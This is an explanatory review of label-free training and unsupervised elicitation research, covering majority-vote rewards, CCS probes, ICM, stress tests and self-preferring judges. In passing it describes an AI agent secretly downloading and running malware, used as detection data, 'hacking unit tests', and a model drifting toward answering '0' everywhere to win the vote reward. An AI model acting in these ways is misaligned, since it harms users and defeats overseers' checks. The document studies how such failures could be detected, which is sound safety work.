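Some gains are also too large for sharpening alone to explain. He et al. report a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that scored 50.8% on competition problems by majority vote over 1,024 responses. After majority-vote training on those problems, its individual responses were right 68.1% of the time. Sharpening each problem separately could not have raised their accuracy much above 51%.

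### Errors that cancel across a batch

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that these puzzles come from looking at one prompt at a time. Training processes prompts in batches, often of a hundred or more. Each prompt contributes a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. Training adds up the gradients and makes a single update. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, each prompt's gradient changes the model's behaviour on every other prompt.

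A single prompt has little influence even on its own answer. Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 or more prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output in all three models they tested. They also looked at 76 prompts whose majority answer was wrong in the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They estimated that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these prompts, because the other prompts outweighed the wrong label.

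They split the majority-vote update into two parts by comparing it with the update that gold labels would have given on the same responses:

majority-vote update = (1 − s) × gold update + sideways part

The shrinkage, s, is the fraction of the gold update that majority voting leaves out. Shrinkage slows the model's learning but doesn't change its direction. The sideways part is misdirection, which changes the model in ways that gold labels would not.

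Wrong labels cause more misdirection when their errors point in the same direction, because errors in random directions mostly cancel. Suppose that each prompt in a batch moves the model one unit north, and that a quarter of the prompts have wrong labels, each adding an error of three units. With 100 prompts, the model moves 100 units north. If the 25 errors point in random directions, their sum has a typical length of 3 × √25 = 15 units, or 15% of the correct movement. With 10,000 prompts, the typical length is 150 units, or 1.5% of the correct movement, although a quarter of the labels are still wrong. If all the errors point east, they add up to 75 units in the smaller batch and 7,500 in the larger one, so misdirection stays at 75% of the correct movement however large the batch is.

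Real majority-vote errors were close to the first case. On average, the errors from two different prompts were no more aligned than gradients from a random reward. But gold gradients shared a small component across prompts, which became larger than the prompt-specific parts in batches of more than roughly 40 to 70 prompts.

Wilson and colleagues compared whole updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Even two gold updates from different prompts have a cosine below 1, because much of each update is specific to its prompts. The researchers therefore divided the cosine between majority-vote and gold updates by the geometric mean of the cosines within each kind. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.834 between the two kinds and 0.831 and 0.842 within them, so the corrected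 cosine was 0.834 ÷ √(0.831 × 0.842), or about 1.00. It was about 1 for all five Qwen and Llama models tested, though it can slightly exceed 1 because it is a ratio of estimates.

They then corrupted the gold labels, again using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One version flipped labels at random. Another flipped about as many by a shared rule, marking the longest correct responses as incorrect and the shortest incorrect responses as correct.

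| Reward | Share of responses scored wrongly | Corrected cosine with gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Gold labels, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold labels, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold labels, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.42 |

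When a fifth of the labels were wrong, random errors preserved the direction of the update, but errors that followed a length rule preserved almost none of it. A short calculation explains the random case. If each gold reward r, which is 0 or 1, has a chance ε of being flipped, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Training subtracts the average reward for the prompt, which cancels the constant ε and leaves only the factor 1 − 2ε to scale the update. When ε is 20%, this factor is 0.6, so random flips shrink the expected update by 40% without changing its direction.

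An auditor who knows only that 80% of the labels are right can't tell these two cases apart. Knowing that the errors share a direction isn't enough either, because the harm depends on the direction. The reward model's errors were at least as closely aligned with each other as the length rule's, yet its corrected cosine was 0.98. Self-certainty also varied a great deal between models, with a cosine of 0.95 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in the first training batch and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting for response length removed most of that difference.

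Wilson and colleagues had to exclude prompts for which all 16 responses were wrong from their main analysis, because these prompts have no gold gradient to compare with. Gold labels give all 16 responses the same reward, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update, while majority voting may still reward some of them. When they included these prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the size of the gold update, although the corrected cosine remained near 1. Auditors have particular reason to care about these prompts because the model is most consistently wrong on them.

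### From single updates to whole training runs

Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same mathematics problems, once with gold labels and once with majority votes. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems that were not in the training set. By step 20 of the majority-vote run, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the votes would produce. Training on other problems had corrected these answers, as the batch-level account predicts.

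Majority-vote training still did not match training on gold labels. On 500 held-out problems, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote training and to 0.845 with gold labels. Single-response accuracy rose by 24 and 26 percentage points, respectively. Majority-vote training therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the gold-label gain in single-response accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in 64-response accuracy, so an evaluation that tests one response per prompt would miss most of the difference.

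The gap might come from errors that build up across updates. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold gradients. Their sum therefore grew a little faster than a sum of random errors would. Doubling the prompts per batch did not clearly close the gap, which also suggests that no single update causes it.

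The labels need to come from the current model. Wilson and colleagues relabelled the step-20 responses with majority answers from the original model. These labels were almost as accurate as fresh ones (right on 33% of prompts rather than 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. In earlier work, He and colleagues also saw fast collapse when many updates relied on old votes.

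These results are consistent with the rise and fall that He and colleagues observed. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 26 steps, while majority voting in He and colleagues' main experiments lasted a whole pass of more than 250 steps before it collapsed. Both groups found that votes and gold labels have similar effects early in training. The experiments on single problems are also consistent with this pattern, because a batch of one prompt has no other prompts to outweigh a wrong label.

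Neither group measured whether errors begin to share a direction shortly before collapse, but they could. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn a perfect majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. A model that drifted towards this would make the same error on every prompt, and a larger batch would reinforce that error.

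The batch-level account has other limits. Wilson and colleagues followed only one model through training, from a family that can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. They used only mathematical problems, on which errors may be unusually varied because there are many ways to get an answer wrong. Mistakes about how to treat users may be less varied. A model that gives in to pressure, or that mistakes caution for good advice, could make a similar mistake on thousands of prompts, much as the length rule did. The experiments did not test this or measure side effects on behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

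### Warning signs during training

Developers can track several quantities during a label-free run, most obviously how concentrated the votes are. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2024 AIME problems and found that the leading answer's share of the vote rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with gold labels. Accuracy rose more slowly than the vote share and levelled off soon after the vote share reached its ceiling.

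Concentration also occurs in sound training runs. In the gold run by Wilson and colleagues, the leading answer's share rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps, but its accuracy changed little. In the runs on 32 problems by He and colleagues, agreement approached 100% without a collapse. A rising vote share shows that the model is sharpening. The rise is most worrying when agreement approaches 100% on a large and varied set of prompts, since even a good model should remain unsure about some of them. In He and colleagues' comparison of Qwen models, agreement stayed between 30% and 60% in the stable runs and reached 100% by step 180 in the others.

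Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. A steep drop is not a reliable warning sign. Although He and colleagues found that majority-vote training lowers entropy faster than gold training does, the entropy of the majority-vote model rose sharply after step 15 in the runs by Wilson and colleagues. Models that started with higher entropy also collapsed sooner in the comparison by He and colleagues, who conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and does not determine the outcome. An auditor who sees an unusual change in entropy should read the responses. Very short answers, repeated text and missing final answers are all visible without labels, although a model can also fail while writing fluent prose of normal length.

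Distance from the starting model is a third candidate. He and colleagues measured it as the average difference between the log-probabilities that the trained and original models give to the trained model's responses. After 600 steps, it was 0.057 for the model trained on 32 problems, which stayed stable, and about twice that for the model trained on 512, which collapsed. The difference is small and comes from one kind of task, so it doesn't suggest a threshold that would apply elsewhere. A model also has to move away from its starting point to improve, so distance is more useful for deciding where to look than for judging whether something has gone wrong.

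He et al. propose a more specific measure, the Model Collapse Step, which is the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1% when a model is trained with majority-vote rewards. Models that took more steps to reach that point gained more from later training with gold labels. The measure is meant to help choose a promising starting model without a full training run on each candidate, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full runs would have.

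Reward accuracy cannot be calculated without ground-truth labels, although the paper states that it can. It is the share of responses for which the majority-vote reward equals the reward that the correct answer would have given. Suppose that of 8 responses, 3 give the most common answer, which is wrong, 2 give the right answer, and 3 give other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the first 3 and wrongly withholds a reward from the next 2. It is right only about the last 3, so reward accuracy is 3 out of 8. Reward accuracy falls to 0 if training makes all 8 responses give the same wrong answer, and rises to 1 if they all give the right answer. All 8 responses receive the majority-vote reward in both cases, so telling the two cases apart requires an answer key.

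The training behind the Model Collapse Step uses no labels, which may be what the paper means, but labels are needed to identify the step at which a model collapses. The vote share is not a reliable substitute, because it also reaches 100% in stable runs. The measure may also predict less than its correlation suggests. In the fast version of the test, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. These form two widely separated groups, so much of the correlation could reflect a general difference between the weaker and stronger models. Auditors can use the measure where answer keys exist, as in mathematics, but it gives no early warning about behaviour that nobody has labelled.

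## When the method learns a different concept from the one intended

A set of labels can be consistent with one another and still describe the wrong property. Suppose a model has to sort 1,000 answers about food safety into good and bad. For most questions, such as whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat, the cautious answer is correct. Labels that mark every cautious answer as good would therefore look much like labels that mark every correct answer as good. They would differ only on questions where the cautious answer is wrong, such as whether crystallised honey is safe to eat.

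Both sets of labels follow a simple rule, so the model could predict each label from the others in its set. An algorithm that searches for labels that predict one another will tend to find labels that follow the salient feature, which is the property the model represents most strongly. If that property is caution, the labels will be wrong in the same direction on every question like the one about honey.

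### The search for truth inside a model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find out what a model represents as true without relying on what it writes. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true and the other is false, but the most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true. If the probe gives the "Yes"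 statement probability p₊ and the "No" statement probability p₋, training minimises

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Neither term uses the correct answers. The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

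CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy both terms of the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy them. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 whenever the question contains the word "cat", and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible. The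 proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a simple probe could represent these properties.

Experiments showed that training does find some of these unintended concepts. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to distinguish perfectly between prompts ending in "Banana" and prompts ending in "Shed".

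A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character presented as an expert whom everyone copies. Her opinions were random, and the probes predicted them instead of the reviews' sentiment. In another experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt stated that Alice always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies and the right answer about other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

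The researchers acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion itself. In the film experiment, the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt. CCS was not meant to find either property.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most. PCA does not use the rule that probabilities should add up to 1, yet its predictions were similar to those of CCS. This suggests that CCS worked mainly because truth was a prominent feature of the original datasets, and that the rule contributed little.

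Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods with more consistency rules to avoid distractions like "Banana" but not ones like Alice's opinion. A model that predicts text by many kinds of people needs to represent what those people believe, and a political movement's beliefs can be as consistent as a set of facts. Burns had suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be far too many for this to work.

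### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most prominent later method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It also searches for labels that fit together, but it uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. The labels must be mutually predictable as well as logically consistent.

To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The consistency rules are simple. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and if answer A is better than answer B, then B is not better than A. The score for a set of labels is

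U = αP − I

where P is the sum of log-probabilities, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets how much predictability counts. The researchers started with α = 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code.
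4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must statements 3 and 4. This leaves 4 of the 16 possible sets of labels. Of these, "false, true, false, true" best fits the model's idea of harmlessness. The example in the paper has no numbers, but some invented probabilities show how the score works:

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | U |
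|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The second row is the mirror image of the first and equally consistent. It scores lower only because of what the model has already learned about the meaning of "harmless". The wording of the task therefore provides information that would otherwise have to come from labels.

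The last row has the best score even though its labels contradict each other. They break two rules, and the formula counts each violation twice. But identical labels are easy to predict, and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

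1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, with a probability that shrinks as the fall gets larger and the search goes on.
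5. It returns to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

They tested this with Llama 3.1 models on three main tasks. In the first, the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In the second, it judges answers to TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. The third, Alpaca, is closest to alignment because the model decides which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The table shows accuracy after training on labels from different sources, and the accuracy of CCS probes.

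| Task | ICM labels | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

Each human label for Alpaca came from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people, so a method that beats the human labels is beating fairly noisy ones. In a fourth task, the model guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM and gold labels both reached about 80%, while human annotators scored 60%.

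Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined somebody who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the algorithm only which of two poems was better, and it did no better than chance. ICM can bring out a concept that the model already associates with the task description, but it can't discover an arbitrary preference. Chance performance is a fairly safe way to fail, and better than confidently finding a different concept, because the labels would not train the model towards any other consistent preference.

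### Training an assistant

For a larger test, the researchers trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They adapted ICM to label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train one assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

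The judge was a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, so it may share some of the assistants' preferences. The reward models differed more than the assistants did. With 5,000 training pairs, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average, and on two difficult sets of comparisons it reached 66% while most of the others were close to chance. It is unclear why the better reward model did not produce a better assistant. The judge may have missed a difference between the assistants, or the difference between the reward models may rarely have mattered on the training prompts.

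Wen and colleagues suggest keeping people in the process to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. In a shorter account of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, they say that the method provides "limited control" over the resulting model's behaviour.

### Checking a result that looked too good

The researchers at first thought their results were "clearly too good to be true" because the accuracies were so close to those from real labels. They checked for an accidental label leak by repeating the experiment on different datasets, running the algorithm on a copy of the data file without the labels, and having one co-author reproduce the findings with another model and separately written code.

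Wen and colleagues also tested whether these tasks tolerate bad labels, so that any set as accurate as ICM's would work equally well. They randomly corrupted gold labels until the accuracy was exactly the same, then used each set as examples in prompts. ICM's labels worked substantially better. The researchers suspect that these labels better match the model's own understanding of the task. Unlike random mistakes, mistakes that follow from the model's own version of a concept don't make it harder to recognise from examples.

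This rules out one trivial explanation, but it doesn't show that the model's concept is the right one. Labels that consistently marked cautious answers as good would also be easy for a model to follow. The evidence that ICM found the intended concepts is its benchmark accuracy, which is measured against outside answers. For GSM8K, some of that outside judgement came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked the intermediate steps of each solution.

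*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) later reported a leak that the original checks could easily miss. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA relied on the true labels, because two answers to the same question could have the same label only if they were both true or both false. For example, the dataset has several wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital. The rule requires the algorithm to mark all of them true or all of them false. If it correctly marks one false, it gets the others right without having to assess them. Deleting the labels from a file would not prevent this if the file still recorded which answers belong together.

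The leak probably explains only part of the TruthfulQA result. Wen and colleagues also ran ICM on that dataset without any consistency rule, and it did only moderately worse.

Shrivastava and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the method. They ran the published code with settings that the original researchers confirmed, but on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. Here too, they would have needed gold labels to find the best time to stop.

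They also found that simpler methods nearly matched ICM's published results. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example scored within one percentage point of a prompt with several correctly labelled ones. On both Alpaca and GSM8K, training on the model's first guesses after removing contradictions nearly matched ICM's results. Coming close to gold labels on these datasets is therefore weaker evidence for ICM than it first appears. The comparison also used small training sets. With the full sets, which were more than ten times larger, training on gold labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained less, stayed level or collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size.

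### Three stress tests

The usual benchmarks have other convenient properties. Truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

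They used bootstrapping instead of ICM. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels included in the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues had previously found that this produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. The experiments also did not include any method that fine-tunes the model. Their results are therefore good evidence about the general approach but weaker evidence about ICM.

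**Distracting features.** The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed uncertainty but said a professor had given a certain answer, which matched the correct solution half the time. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead punctuated one solution with exclamation marks, most methods lost less than 5 points, and when they changed its tense, most lost less than 2. The loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

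In another experiment, the researchers added no text. They took statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated and asked whether each one was factually correct. Every method except combinations of PCA probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, the methods answered well. On comments from a news site, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness.

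This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues predicted, and it shows that the problem affects methods that use the model's answers as well as probes. It also shows that a task description does not always select the right set of labels. The words "factually correct" were not enough here, although "harmless" was enough in the example about lying and honesty.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a remedy for distracting features. CCS removes only the most prominent difference within each pair of statements, and the next most prominent difference may still not be truth. The proposed method, Cluster-Norm, groups similar pairs and subtracts a separate average for each group. If the groups happened to follow the professor's opinion, this would remove most of that opinion's influence. When Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on the problems with the professor,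 it did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA.

**Rare bad examples.** People looking for harmful behaviour usually have many harmless examples and few harmful ones. To imitate this, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands in which an AI agent was either doing its assigned task or secretly downloading and running malware. The methods had to give the safe sequences higher scores. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

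When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. The best result, 0.87, came from a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It wasn't trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance could not affect it. But the same approach scored only 0.67 with the smaller model.

Scores were already low when half the training examples were malicious, so imbalance was not the only problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, partly attributes the low scores to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorted them by length would do little better than guessing. However, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.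 A method could gain some accuracy by recognising that model's style, so even the better scores may overstate how well these methods detect malware.

On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as probes trained on a balanced set, or better. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse, as expected. The first result is surprising because CCS and PCA should fail when every training example has the same label. If every claim is wrong, every statement that ends in "Yes" is false and every one that ends in "No" is true, so subtracting the average for each ending should also remove the difference between true and false. An auditor is more likely to have only correct examples than only incorrect ones, since most of what a deployed model does is acceptable.

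**Questions without a right answer.** The last dataset mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims, for example about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of maths scores ÷ variance of all scores

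The result is 100% if a method gives every political claim the same middling score, and 50% if it treats political and mathematical questions alike. Every unsupervised method had a result below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. If the average score is the same for both kinds of question, a result below 60% means the political scores varied at least two-thirds as much as the mathematical ones.

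The methods failed in two ways. Some probes mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics, the most obvious difference in this rather artificial dataset. Bootstrapping was good at mathematics but, as Canavan and colleagues explain, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. If developers trained a model on those labels, they would reward one side's political opinions as though they were facts, even though nothing in their training objective referred to politics.

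The researchers also tested two possible improvements. One was to combine up to 256 probes, hoping that truth would be among the features they found even if it wasn't the most prominent. The other was to use labels from an easy task to choose or adjust the probes. Neither worked reliably across all three challenges. Combining PCA probes stopped the methods from following political leaning in the PolitiFact statements, but not from following toxicity in the news comments.

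### Why these failures are silent

Even these disappointing scores depended partly on labels. A CCS or PCA probe separates statements into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is true, which is another case of the mirror problem. Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, treating each group in turn as the true one, and kept the better result. Canavan and colleagues did the same, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as 0.7, and no unsupervised probe can score below 0.5. They also took activations from the part of the network where CCS worked best on the original GSM8K problems, and identifying that part requires an answer key.

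In principle, a logical rule could settle the direction, as the rule about cities and animals did for noun phrases. Burns and colleagues suggest using statements joined by "and", because if all the labels were reversed, some of these statements would be labeled true even though one of their parts was labeled false. But they did not use this check in their main experiments, and it would not help if the probe had found the wrong feature.

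Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method may fail silently on the tasks it was designed for, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody has gold labels for that task, so nobody would see a drop in accuracy. The method's own score, U, does not reveal the failure either. If political leaning is easier for a model to predict than truth, labels based on political leaning will be more mutually predictable and can receive a higher U than the correct labels.

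An auditor can still test for a particular distraction without knowing the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding an irrelevant feature to the prompts and measuring whether it affects the labels. Suppose an auditor adds a professor's endorsement to one of two answers at random. If the endorsement has no effect, the method should pick the endorsed answer about 50% of the time. If the method picks it 80% of the time, the endorsement is influencing the labels. The test works because the auditor knows which answers were endorsed. It is less useful for a property such as political leaning, which is part of the statement itself, and it can't reveal a distraction that nobody thought to test. A small set of gold labels would help the auditor find some of the distractions this test misses.

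### When coherence should lead to truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why coherence so often settles on the right concept, even though it can settle on the wrong one. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. That probability is the probability of the first answer, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. ICM's measure of predictability is slightly different because ICM predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

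One of their examples concerns the sauces people put on burgers and fries. Suppose a model gives mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries a probability of 35% each, and mayonnaise a probability of 30% on either. Taken separately, mustard and ketchup are better guesses than mayonnaise. But suppose also that people who put mayonnaise on one always put it on the other. The probability of mayonnaise on both is then 30%, while the probability of mustard with ketchup is only 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. Choosing the most coherent answers can therefore mean rejecting the more likely answer to every individual question in favour of answers that share a pattern. This is useful when the pattern is truth, but harmful when it is something like a political outlook.

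A set of answers with a high probability also has a short description. In an efficient code, a set with probability 1 in 2ᴸ takes about L bits. Searching for coherent answers is therefore a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated explanations so that a method doesn't just memorise its training labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a set of answers takes L bits to describe and N of the questions have gold labels, then with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on all the questions differs from accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

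√[(2L + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) ÷ 2N]

The difference is at most about 10 percentage points for a 100-bit description with 10,000 gold labels, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 labels it is at most about 32 points, and with no labels the formula gives no guarantee.

They reply that the pretrained model already contains the supervision. They prove that one guarantee on accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. They acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the worst case and that they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation in practice. The guarantee also assumes some gold labels. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone would have the same effect, but support this only with an informal argument. Methods that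 use no labels depend on that conjecture.

Qiu and colleagues also consider the objection that coherence might lead to a conspiracy theory as easily as to the truth. They respond that a pretrained model knows so much that most false belief systems will conflict with something it has learned. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged them directly. But honest solutions to related problems raised each other's probability more than deceptive ones did, so a coherence-based measure favoured the honest solutions.

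That result is encouraging for largely unrelated mistakes, such as false steps in different proofs, which give each other little support. But people often hold the same combinations of political opinions, and these combinations appear many times in pretraining text. A model can learn those patterns accurately and therefore rate a politically consistent set of labels as more coherent than a factually correct one.

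The theory is therefore compatible with the failures in the stress tests. It requires a model that is good at predicting right answers, while pretraining produces a model that is good at predicting text. These skills overlap a great deal in school mathematics, but less where many people share a mistake, defer to an authority or disagree along political lines. The preference for poems about the sun is a simpler case, since nothing in the model's training would connect that preference with the task. But the theory is better at explaining such failures afterwards than at predicting them, because measuring how closely a model matches the right answers requires knowing them.

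Even with a good model, too much optimisation can cause harm. Qiu and colleagues applied their own algorithm to GSM8K problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 45.9%. Some of that gap is luck, since the best of 40 noisy results will always look good. They suggest stopping early, which again assumes that someone can measure the decline. They also warn that over-optimisation may be worse for alignment than for accuracy. A small mismatch between the model's preferences and the intended ones should reduce accuracy only slightly, but if those preferences are what keeps the model aligned, optimising them hard could do unlimited damage.

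The right answers to moral questions are hard to determine. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to three benchmarks of moral judgement, partly because people's moral frameworks differ and reliable gold labels are hard to build. The same difficulty affects any evaluation of the result. A high score would show that ICM's labels match the views of the people who wrote the benchmark's answers, but an auditor would still have to decide whether the developers meant to teach those views.

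## When a model judges or teaches itself

In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes and ranks the answers, so one mistake can affect both jobs. If the model usually answers, wrongly, that reheating makes rice left out overnight safe to eat, it will probably also rank that answer highly, and training will make the answer more common.

The judge used in training can't also audit the result. Suppose its score for an answer is the answer's quality plus a bonus for a confident tone, and the average score rises from 7 to 9. Quality may have risen from 6 to 8 while the bonus stayed at 1, or the bonus may have risen from 1 to 3 while quality stayed at 6. Training optimized the total, and the judge's score would show the same improvement in both cases.

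A judge that favours its own writing distorts an audit more than it distorts the training loop. In the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, the judge writes all the answers it ranks, so a fixed bonus for its own writing raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. An audit usually compares the trained model with another model, so only one model's answers get the bonus.

### Measuring self-preference

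Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality justifies. In numbers,

self-preference = share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which its own answer is better

The last term needs a standard from outside the judge, such as an answer key. Suppose three judges each compare 100 of their own answers with another model's, and each judge's own answer is better in 70 cases:

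| Judge | Picks own answer when it is better (70 cases) | Picks own answer when it is worse (30 cases) | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Self-favouring | 70 | 10 | +10 points |

An auditor who expected a fair judge to pick its own answer half the time would call all three biased. The accurate judge picks its own answers 70% of the time only because those answers are better. The noisy judge also scores 0, but only because its two kinds of mistake cancel out.

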